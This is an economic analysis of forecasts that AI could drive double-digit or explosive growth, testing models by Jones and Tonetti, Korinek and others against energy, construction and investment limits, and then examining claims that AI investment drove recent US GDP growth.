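Reaching Amodei's range requires about 8 to 13 percentage points on top of normal growth. Every row for office work except the first reaches 8 points if the change takes five years. Only the last two rows do if it takes ten, and none does if it takes twenty. So office automation alone can produce double-digit growth for about five years, provided that AI takes over nearly all office work in that time and, at the lower values of σ, that displaced workers quickly find other productive work.

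At σ = 0.3, ten years of 10 percent growth would require AI to make 41 percent of GDP free if the freed inputs move to other work, and 83 percent if other inputs stay fixed. For 15 percent growth, the shares are 57 and 94 percent (own calculations throughout). All four shares are larger than the third of GDP that Jones and Tonetti count as cognitive work, so at this σ AI would have to do a good deal of physical work as well.

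### Automation as a continuing process

Sustained double-digit growth needs AI to take over new kinds of work every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in a sector and judge which ones machines already did each year. In US private business, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

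As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones. As long as capital's share of income is stable, output per worker then grows at roughly the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With the historical average automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4 percent, close to the 2.3 percent that Jones and Tonetti find in the data. By the same relation, growth of 10 percent requires machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth of 15 percent requires about 10.5 percent (own calculation). Those rates are four to six times the historical average, and even in the computer industry the rate was only 4.2 percent. At 7 percent a year, machines would do half of today's remaining human work within ten years.

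Jones and Tonetti then build a model to project future growth. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks in both production and research. Growth speeds up, but slowly, because people still do the remaining tasks and barely improve at them. In the slow version of the model, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in private business generally. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points faster, as they have in the computer industry.

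The results moved noticeably in the first months of 2026.

| Version | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent in 2060 | none |
| March 29 | output 13 percent above trend in 2060 | growth of 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040 |
| May 1 (Jones's slides) | output 15 percent above trend in 2060 | growth of 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13.0 percent in 2040 |

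Jones and Tonetti posted a draft in January with a warning that its numbers would change. It had no fast case, so a reader would have concluded that AI barely matters before 2060. By May, the project included a path that reaches Amodei's range by 2040. Jones and Tonetti published another version with the National Bureau of Economic Research on November 23, still subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

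The fast case is more a thought experiment than a forecast. In the March version, it starts at 4.2 percent growth in 2020, a pace the United States has not sustained in the 2020s. If machines kept improving at that rate, income would become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

In the slow case, long-run growth is very sensitive to the automation rate. Growth eventually explodes if a measure of feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, exceeds 1. To estimate Φ, they divide the automation rate by 1 − σ, add workers' own improvement (0.5 percent a year), and divide the sum by initial output growth (3 percent). Φ is exactly 1 at an automation rate of 1.75 percent. The measured rate is 1.7 percent, and it comes from a chatbot's judgment of which tasks machines did in each decade. With their calibrated Φ of 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year.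 If the true automation rate were half the measured one, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth about 1.3 percent (own calculation). The paths hardly differ for the next 75 years, so the sensitivity matters little for a claim about the 2030s, but the model cannot settle whether growth will eventually explode.

### Scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues present a set of growth paths produced by varying a few inputs, chiefly the share of tasks that AI can affect, how widely firms use it, the gain per task, and how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one. They attach no probabilities to the results. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, according to the author note in a Chinese translation of one of his earlier articles, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). The March version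 of Jones's paper with Tonetti predates that job.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Growth rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 2.4 percent |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 5.4 percent |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher | 15.4 percent |

Only the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, reaches Amodei's range. Even there, growth is 15 percent only at the end of the period. If growth without AI is about 2 percent, output is about 17 percent above the no-AI path in 2029 and 32 percent above it in 2030, so nearly half of the gain comes in the last year (own calculation). The model stops in 2030, largely because it leaves out robots, so it provides no evidence that growth would stay at 15 percent.

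The 32 percent gain passes a rough check against the formula. Korinek and colleagues use σ = 0.5, and at that value making 13 percent of GDP free raises output by 32 percent if the freed inputs move to other work. Thirteen percent of GDP is a little over a fifth of labor income at the 60 percent labor share they assume. That is well below the value of half of all cognitive work, so output could rise by 32 percent even if AI saved only part of the cost of that work. In the scenario, however, workers do not move smoothly, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

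*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a post from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, likens the extreme scenario to China's growth over the past quarter century. The comparison understates the claim. China's growth averaged about 10 percent a year over its fastest decades, which would multiply an economy by 11 in 25 years, compared with 36 at 15.4 percent a year (own calculation). China could also adopt technology already developed by richer countries, which the richest countries cannot do.

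The research group Epoch AI gets much faster growth from GATE, its simulation of AI investment and automation. In its *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but explosive growth requires automating closer to 50 to 70 percent of them.

This is compatible with the weak-links result. If the automated tasks make up 30 percent of GDP and the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, output doubles at σ = 0.5 and rises by two thirds at σ = 0.3. An economy growing 20 percent a year instead of 2 percent gains that much in three to four and a half years (own calculation). So the formula gives the GATE figure if AI goes from almost nothing to 30 percent of tasks in about four years. Spread over twenty years, the same automation adds between 2.6 and 3.6 points a year. The disagreement is therefore mostly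 about how fast automation happens.

### The argument of Moll and Imas

Moll and Imas think an explosion in what AI can do has already begun, and they show that a textbook growth model produces double-digit growth once machines replace labor, because labor no longer limits the value of extra capital. But they consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would be two to two and a half times the normal rate.

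In their view, forecasts of double-digit growth depend on five assumptions that must all hold:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, instead of shifting their money to personal services or to goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value.
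- AI automates research well enough to make technology itself grow explosively.

The second assumption is the weak-links argument stated in terms of spending. When σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on a task as it gets cheaper, as happened with computers, and further improvement in that task adds less and less to growth.

The third assumption needs some care. Since total income equals total output, the money to buy the extra output will exist. But demand could still fall short if the income goes to people or companies that save most of it while firms see no reason to invest. Extra saving does not by itself create investment, and in a slump output falls to match what people buy. The objection therefore depends on who receives the income and whether they spend it, which we cannot test with a growth model that assumes full employment of capital and labor.

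A short burst of growth doesn't require all five assumptions to hold. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent even though AI's effect on research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent. The calculations above also give double-digit growth for five years at σ = 0.3, although spending on office work falls to nothing. Both results depend almost entirely on the first assumption, fast and widespread automation. The list is more convincing for growth that lasts longer, because something other than office work then has to keep improving.

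Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Their essay makes a stronger claim than the bet does, since growth of 12 percent in 2032 would contradict the essay but they could still win the bet.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

Some critics accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they would last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would direct research at whatever task was holding up production, because improving it would be most profitable. If AI can do all the office work and only nursing, construction and a few other jobs hold output back, money and talent will go to improving those jobs.

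This reply is plausible as a description of incentives, but the effect would have to be large. Once office work is free, output grows at the rate at which the remaining tasks improve, so for 10 percent growth, directed research would have to raise productivity in work such as nursing and construction by about 10 percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's table of past productivity growth, only computer manufacturing exceeded that rate, at 12.8 percent. Total factor productivity rose 3.3 percent a year in agriculture from 1950 to 2021, one of the best long records of any industry, and 1.7 percent a year in car manufacturing from 1987 to 2017.

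A second group of replies treats AI as an additional workforce. In Coey's version, digital workers are a separate input whose number grows with investment in AI, while the human labor force hardly grows. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had made a fuller version of the argument. An AI labor force can expand quickly, and an economy that can add workers as easily as machines has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles output, because the larger economy also produces more ideas. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

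Digital workers change the result only if they can also take over tasks in B. A billion of them who can write contracts but cannot install wiring would not increase the supply of wiring. In the formula, such workers increase only A, which the calculation for office work already sets to infinity.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. If general-purpose robots took over all but the last 5 percent of tasks during a 20-year transition, the extra growth at σ = 0.3 would be 6.6 points a year if other inputs stayed fixed and 24 points if the freed inputs moved to other tasks (own calculation). The second figure ignores physical limits such as energy and land, but it shows that a small remainder of human work doesn't by itself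 rule out double-digit growth for two decades. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. The forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier.

The remaining reply is that automated research could speed itself up. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce the research-driven acceleration that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found in another 2026 paper, so their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Their model assumes that physical tasks hold back research, and it leaves out some of the ways that research and automation advance each other. These omissions matter less for a forecast that ends in 2030 than for one that ends in 2040.

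Jones and Tonetti include feedback from ideas to automation and back, but they assume that new ideas get harder to find at the same rate as in the past. Coey doubts that this rate will continue, because AI may help scientists search and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti represent the rate with φ, which they set at −2. A higher φ means that past discoveries add less to the difficulty of finding new ones. Raising φ to −1.8 is enough to make growth eventually explode in the slow case (own calculation), though this could still take many decades. Even in the fast case, where the feedback is twice as strong, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people go on doing some of the tasks in research and production until machines can do all of them.

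## The claim that the economy could grow 30 percent a year or faster

In Jones's fastest case, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040, with people still doing some of the work. A stronger claim is that world output could grow 30 percent a year or faster if machines could do nearly all work, including physical work.

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added machine intelligence to a standard growth model, and growth rose from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which reviews both, Davidson put the chance of crossing that threshold this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of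 widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 are about even. They count a year as explosive if the world's real output exceeds its highest earlier level by more than 30 percent, so one year of such growth is enough, but a rebound from a crash does not qualify.

Later versions of the claim go further. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI systems far smarter than people would solve robotics within years and that an "industrial explosion" would follow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year. That is growth of about 100 percent a year in physical output, such as steel and machines, not in GDP.

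At 30 percent a year, output doubles in 2.6 years and rises 14-fold in ten. World GDP would go from $120 trillion to about $1,650 trillion, or about $200,000 for each of today's 8 billion people, compared with $15,000 now (own calculation). At an ordinary growth rate of 3.5 percent a year, the world economy would take a century to grow 31-fold, compared with 13 years at 30 percent.

### Energy and waste heat

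World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts it at 655, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). These totals average 19 and 21 terawatts over the year, or roughly 20. If energy use grew in step with output at 30 percent a year, it would reach about 280 terawatts after ten years and 3,800 after twenty.

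About 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, which is 4,500 times current energy use. Solar panels that convert a fifth of average sunlight would have to cover an area about the size of Australia to supply 280 terawatts. To supply 3,800 terawatts, they would have to cover two thirds of all land, including ice sheets (own calculation).

Heat is a tighter limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can shed extra heat only by warming until it radiates more to space. Climate scientists' central estimate is that a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.9 watts per square meter, eventually warms the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius, or one degree for every 1.3 watts per square meter. Spread over the Earth's surface, 280 terawatts is 0.54 watts per square meter, enough for about 0.4 degrees of warming. At 3,800 terawatts the warming would be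 nearly 6 degrees, on top of any greenhouse warming, although the oceans would delay the full effect (own calculation). These figures apply to fossil, nuclear and fusion energy. Most of the sunlight that a solar panel captures would have become heat anyway, so panels warm the planet only to the extent that they are darker than the ground they cover.

| | 30 percent a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
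| Output after ten years | 14 times | 1,024 times |
| Energy use after ten years, if it grows in step | 280 terawatts | 20,000 terawatts |
| Time until energy use equals all sunlight at the surface | 32 years | 12 years |

By our calculations, sunlight would not limit a decade of 30 percent growth, but it could limit Binder's yearly doubling. At that pace, energy use by the tenth year would require more than a fifth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

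Erdil and Besiroglu ran a similar check and found room for energy use to grow by three orders of magnitude. They put the sunlight that hits the Earth at 44,000 terawatts and energy use at 40 terawatts. Their figure for sunlight is about a quarter of the true one, probably because they multiplied the average sunlight per square meter over the whole globe by the area of the Earth's shadow. Their figure for energy use is twice the true one. Both mistakes understate the room for growth, and the actual ratio is about eight times theirs.

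### Growth with less energy per dollar

Energy use need not grow as fast as output. Over roughly the past 75 years, world energy use has grown sixfold while the economy has grown fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. A decade of 30 percent growth would also multiply output by about fourteen. If that growth took only six times the energy, the world would use 120 terawatts after ten years instead of 280.

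That may be too generous, because the earlier saving built up over decades. Efficiency improved by about 1 percent in 2024 and 1.8 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025). Ten years at 1.8 percent would lower the 280 terawatts only to about 230. But an economy that grows fourteenfold in a decade replaces or adds nearly all its equipment in that time, so efficient designs would spread faster than they do now.

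Electrification could save a large amount of energy, but only once. Fossil fuels supply 86 percent of primary energy, and roughly two thirds of their energy is lost in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. If electricity replaced all of that fuel without those losses, the world could do the same work with about 43 percent of the energy. At 30 percent annual growth, this would delay any energy limit by a little over three years (own calculation). This is an upper estimate because fuel burned for heat loses much less energy than fuel burned in engines.

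### The speed of construction

If the world economy grew 30 percent in the first year without becoming more energy-efficient, the world would have to add 180 exajoules of energy supply. It added 10 exajoules in 2025. GreentechLead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025* reports that solar generation rose by a record 600 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 68 gigawatts. Adding 180 exajoules in a year means adding about 6 terawatts of primary energy, or some 2 terawatts of electricity if each unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. That is nearly 30 times the record solar increase.

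Total solar energy grew 30 percent in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), so at least one large industry already grows that fast. If yearly solar additions keep growing at that rate, they will reach 2 terawatts in about 13 years (own calculation). By then, a world economy that had been growing 30 percent a year would need far more than 2 terawatts of new supply each year.

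The same difficulty applies to capital in general. By definition, the growth rate of the capital stock is net investment divided by the stock, and in steady growth output grows at the same rate. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, the ratio that Jones and Tonetti use, growth of 30 percent requires net investment of 0.30 × 2.5 = 75 percent of output, before replacing worn-out capital (own calculation). US private investment is 17 to 18 percent of GDP, including replacement. Explosive growth therefore needs much more output from each dollar of capital, a much higher rate of investment, or new technology with the same effect.

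### How fast machines can reproduce themselves

Much of today's capital is houses, offices and shops, which do not help to build more capital. An economy made mostly of mines, steel mills and machine shops could double its capital faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much faster, and Binder's yearly doubling comes from that calculation.

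The calculation starts from input-output tables, in which the Bureau of Economic Analysis records what every US industry buys from every other. The most recent detailed tables are for 2017 and cover 398 usable industries. Companion data give the equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. If people consume nothing and all surplus output becomes new equipment, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

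Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the equipment that wears out, and K the equipment that must be in place. The economy's maximum growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

The equation is easy to solve for a single industry. Suppose a dollar of yearly output requires a dollar's worth of equipment, 40 cents of inputs, and 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment. If the other 50 cents all goes to new equipment, capacity grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.5 a year, which is 65 percent over a full year. Growth of 30 percent a year corresponds to a rate of 0.26.

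In the model, robots and computers replace workers and are treated like any other capital goods. A robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car. A server with its share of the data center costs $425,000 and does the cognitive work of more than a hundred workers. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 with factories running at emergency rates, as in a wartime mobilization, and stopping only for maintenance and cooling.

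The table shows how the growth rate falls as the assumptions become more realistic. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it. We calculated the percentages from the published rates.

| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run at emergency rates |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 0.61 (84 percent a year) | 0.85 (134 percent) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (75 percent) | 0.79 (120 percent) |
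| Mining and energy cost twice as much | 0.51 (67 percent) | 0.70 (101 percent) |
| Equipment takes a month to enter service, buildings six | 0.45 (57 percent) | 0.59 (80 percent) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (26 percent) | 0.32 (38 percent) |

The last row matters most for the claim. A standard model of saving predicts that, at such high returns, people would consume about half of what the economy makes. That would lower the growth rate from far above 30 percent to around 30 percent. Growth would fall short of 30 percent if factories run as they do now, but exceed it if they run at emergency rates.

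### Payback times and the switch to solar power

An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce everything the industry contributes, directly or through suppliers, to a copy of that equipment. For power plants, it is the time they need to generate the electricity used to build replicas of themselves, including the electricity used to make the steel and the machines. An industry with a payback time of T years cannot grow faster than 1/T per year.

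Payback times show which industry limits growth. The figures below come from the same series and use the setup of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, which keeps emergency operating rates and removes offices, payroll departments and other costs that exist only because firms employ people.

| Industry | Payback time, current technology | Payback time, electrified economy with solar power |
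|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 (doubling in 7 months)** | **0.48 (doubling in 17 months)** |

The whole economy grows much more slowly than any single payback time suggests, because a power plant also needs steel, machines and buildings, and the economy must make more of all of them at once. In the solar economy, energy is the bottleneck because solar panels take a lot of energy to make and return it slowly. The power industry alone limits the growth rate to 0.64, not far above the 0.48 for the whole economy.

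The solar figure is the better guide to sustained growth because oil use would largely exhaust the reserves by the time the economy had grown fourfold, which takes a little over five years at 30 percent. Burning coal on that scale would wreck the climate. The first post in the series gives a rate of 0.45 for solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs and before accounting for construction delays or consumption. If those lower the rate in the same proportion as in the table of growth rates, it falls to about 0.2, or 23 percent a year (own calculation). With present methods and ordinary saving, a solar economy therefore falls somewhat short of explosive growth.

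However, present methods are not the best ones for a robot economy. When labor costs almost nothing, it makes sense to use old designs that need more workers and less machinery, such as a 1947 steel mill, and to build cheap equipment that wears out quickly. With such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* gives a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which is a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate assumes that all output is reinvested, and the paper does not repeat the check on resource depletion for it.

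Construction delays limit how much such improvements can help. If equipment would reproduce at an annual rate *a* without delay, but takes L years to enter service, its actual rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gL). With a delay of six months and *a* = 2, g is 1.1. Doubling *a* to 4 raises g only to 1.7 (own calculation).

### The start of the build-out

These are rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US economy produces a lot of health care and housing but very few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models the shift from the current mix, using energy output as a rough measure of total output because everything takes energy to make. Even if the economy invests all it can without cutting consumption below today's level, energy output cannot double in the first two years after full automation.

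If the economy invests half its output and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3, or growth of 17 and 35 percent a year. If it invests 30 percent, the doublings take 5.3 and 3.2 years, or 14 and 24 percent a year (own calculation). By this measure, growth does not reach 30 percent until several years after full automation, and it reaches that rate by the second doubling only if the economy invests about half its output.

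Erdil and Besiroglu find that 30 percent growth is easier to reach in a simpler model, which has one kind of capital and one kind of AI worker. If a computer that matches a human brain costs $15,000, their estimate at 2023 prices, the economy needs to invest only about 20 percent of output. Their model treats all capital as equally useful for making more capital, so it leaves out the slow change in the mix of industries. They test delays in investment separately and find that these lower predicted growth only slightly. But if matching a brain took ten times as much computing, which they consider possible, the required investment would be 100 percent of output. They expected falling hardware prices to reduce this requirement over time.

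### Forethought's three stages

The research group Forethought instead counts robots. Its *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching a mechanic through a phone camera and suggesting the next step. In the second, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom.

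For the first stage, Forethought multiplies three gains: workers become twice as productive, better management triples firms' productivity, and former office workers double the manual workforce. The product is 12, rounded to 10. A tenfold rise within nine years would be explosive growth even without robots. But the threefold gain from management assumes that every firm could match the top ones. The LessWrong series assumes AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants, a gain of about 17 percent over the average plant. With that figure, the tenfold gain becomes roughly fivefold (own calculation).

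Forethought estimates in two ways how long the robots and factories of the second stage would take to produce their own value. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note prints both in billions), so factories could in principle produce their own value in new capital in about two years. Better management and night shifts might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who earn $40,000 each, so it pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly lengthens this to a year or two, and cheap AI engineering shortens it again to about a year.

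The note's final estimate for the first doublings is "a few years, rather than months or decades," although its main text gives about a year. The difference matters here because an economy growing 30 percent a year doubles every 2.6 years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Later doublings would be faster, because robots get cheaper to make as factories make more of them. Forethought estimates that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population. It also estimates that the Earth could support at most 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. Reaching that limit would take 30 doublings. If the first takes a year and the pace doubles after every third one, all 30 would take about six years (own calculation). In its cautious case, Forethought estimates that doubling times would fall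 to a few days. Its main doubt is that some other kind of equipment might not get cheaper as fast.

The 100 trillion robots would also need more energy than the note suggests. The note assumes 100 watts per robot, the power of a human body, while the LessWrong series assumes about 1,000. Even at 100 watts, the robots would use 10,000 terawatts, or 500 times the world's current energy use. There is a physical limit, but it is far away, and the estimate depends much more on whether the learning curve holds over a billionfold expansion. Transistors have kept getting cheaper over an even larger expansion, but Forethought itself calls their rate of progress an outlier.

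### Land, minerals and energy sources

Buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If construction took up land in proportion to output, 30 percent annual growth would fill the rest in about 16 years (own calculation). Taller buildings and denser factories would make the land last longer, so land is not a limit in the first decade.

Minerals would limit growth only slightly. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much mining equipment per ton over the first several doublings, but this would lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, as Binder points out, so even a large rise in its cost has a small effect.

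The energy source matters more. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) adds energy to a standard growth model and compares crops, coal, oil and solar panels. It finds that only a manufactured source such as solar panels can by itself fuel lasting growth in output per person. Even then, each panel must return enough energy, and either energy must be able to replace the other inputs used to make panels or robots must make the panels. A solar economy built by robots meets the second condition, and the energy payback time of 1.6 years suggests that it could also meet the first, since panels last for decades.

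### Permits and politics

Getting the permit is often the slowest part of building a power line or a mine. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would block AI for decades when the gains are this large. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, and with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the government eventually lifted the bans.

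Binder adds that the build-out would move to wherever governments allow it. Suppose countries that produce 99 percent of world output kept the robots out and grew 3 percent a year, while the remaining 1 percent doubled its output every year. World growth would pass 30 percent after five to six years (own calculation). However, the permissive region would have to get through the slow first doublings on its own and would need enough sun, minerals and land, or trading partners willing to sell them. The calculation supports Binder on a partial ban, but it does not apply if the major powers agree to a ban and enforce it against everyone else.

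### Diminishing returns and consumer demand

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, doubling all research multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, a 25 percent increase. If doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β, growth keeps accelerating whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β above 0.68. The reply's first objection is that the 0.32 would shrink toward zero as researchers multiplied and good ideas ran out. That would weaken the case for accelerating growth, but the objection does not apply to Binder's steady doubling, which assumes no new technology.

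The second objection is that there would be too few buyers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, according to the reply, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as with China's empty housing developments. Investment must eventually serve somebody, but that limit is some way off. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is about nine years of growth at 30 percent. Rival states could also go on buying weapons long after consumers were satisfied. Demand is therefore a stronger objection to several decades of explosive growth than to a single decade.

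### Physical output and measured GDP

Binder's doubling of physical output would not mean 100 percent GDP growth, because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, and products become cheaper as they become abundant. Suppose physical goods make up a third of spending and double in a year while everything else grows 2 percent. GDP then grows 35 percent. If goods later fall to a tenth of spending, GDP grows only 12 percent in a year when they double (own calculation). This is the weak-links effect in the national accounts. An economy could build huge numbers of machines without meeting the definition of explosive growth, which is based on GDP.

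Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether official statistics might undercount the gains, and find this unlikely to hide explosive growth. One study they cite estimates that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. But falling prices would lower measured growth even with perfect data.

### An upper limit is not a forecast

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy in which machines already do all the work and planners put every industry in the right proportion. Today's economy is far from meeting either condition. By Forethought's count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. In the LessWrong model, the number passes 20 million about four years after full automation. Starting from 100,000, that would mean nearly quadrupling the number every year (own calculation). China's economic growth reached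 15 percent only briefly, even in its fastest decades.

Physical limits would not prevent a decade of 30 percent growth, provided the economy moves off oil. An economy that doubled every year would reach limits set by sunlight and waste heat within about 12 years unless output came to need far less energy. Before reaching those limits, growth this fast depends on whether robots can do almost all physical work, whether governments let firms build at wartime speed, and whether people accept investing about half of everything they produce. The first condition depends on technology, and input-output tables cannot show whether it will be met. No rich country has met the other two outside a major war.

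## The claim that AI investment accounts for almost all recent US growth

Some claims about AI concern growth that official statistics have already recorded, rather than forecasts of explosive growth. The best known comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who wrote on X in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 4 percent of US GDP but 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. The rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*.

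Others soon made the claim stronger. A magazine article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond attributed the 92 percent to "AI investments," although Furman's categories include all office laptops and payroll software. In May 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI until March, wrote that AI was 75 percent of growth in the first quarter and that the trend would probably continue. He added that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy," according to Fortune (2026).

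### How national accounts divide up growth

GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. To find how much one component contributes to growth, statisticians multiply its size by its growth rate:

contribution in percentage points ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × the component's growth rate.

A component worth 4 percent of GDP that grows 25 percent in a year contributes 1 percentage point.

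Imports enter with a minus sign because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys a $100,000 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP does not change because subtracting the import offsets the increase in investment. If 60 percent of the component in the example comes from abroad, and those imports grow as fast as the rest of it, they subtract 0.6 points and leave a net contribution of 0.4 points (own calculation).

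AI investment's net contribution to growth depends on the imported share of the added spending, which can be higher than the imported share of total spending. If companies import all the additional equipment, the net contribution is zero, however fast investment grows.

### The 92 percent

Furman's number is arithmetically plausible. The official estimate of growth for the half-year was about 1.6 percent at an annual rate when he wrote, so 92 percent of it was about 1.5 percentage points. A category worth 4 percent of GDP must grow about 37 percent a year to contribute that much (own calculation). Spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annualized 39 percent in that half-year, according to Fortune (2025), although software, the other part of the category, usually grows more slowly.

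The percentage is high partly because growth was low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised its figures. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, now shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.0 percent in the second, an average of about 2 percent. If equipment and software still account for 1.5 points of that growth, their share has fallen from 92 percent to a little over 70 percent (own calculation).

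AI's share of growth is meaningless in a very weak quarter. Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 0.2 percent, and economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimate that AI-related investment contributed 0.75 points before subtracting imports. By Furman's method, AI would account for 375 percent of growth (own calculation). Contributions in percentage points are therefore better for comparison than shares.

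### Estimates with imports subtracted

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes how the Federal Reserve Board economists made their estimate. They add the contributions of software, data center construction, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Trade statistics do not separate business computers from consumer ones, so the economists reduce the import figure by the share of consumer goods in trade. The method is unofficial because the national accounts have no line for AI. For instance, it counts a new power plant for a steel mill as AI investment and leaves out the communications equipment inside data centers.

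Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that net imports of computer equipment took 0.61 points off the 0.75 points in the fourth quarter of 2025, leaving 0.14. For the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew 2.1 percent, it puts AI investment's contribution at about 1.18 points before subtracting imports and 0.73 after. Those contributions are 56 and 35 percent of growth (own calculation), both well below Sacks' 75 percent.

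| Period | Source | Imports left in | Imports subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | about 1.5 points, 92 percent of growth | not given |
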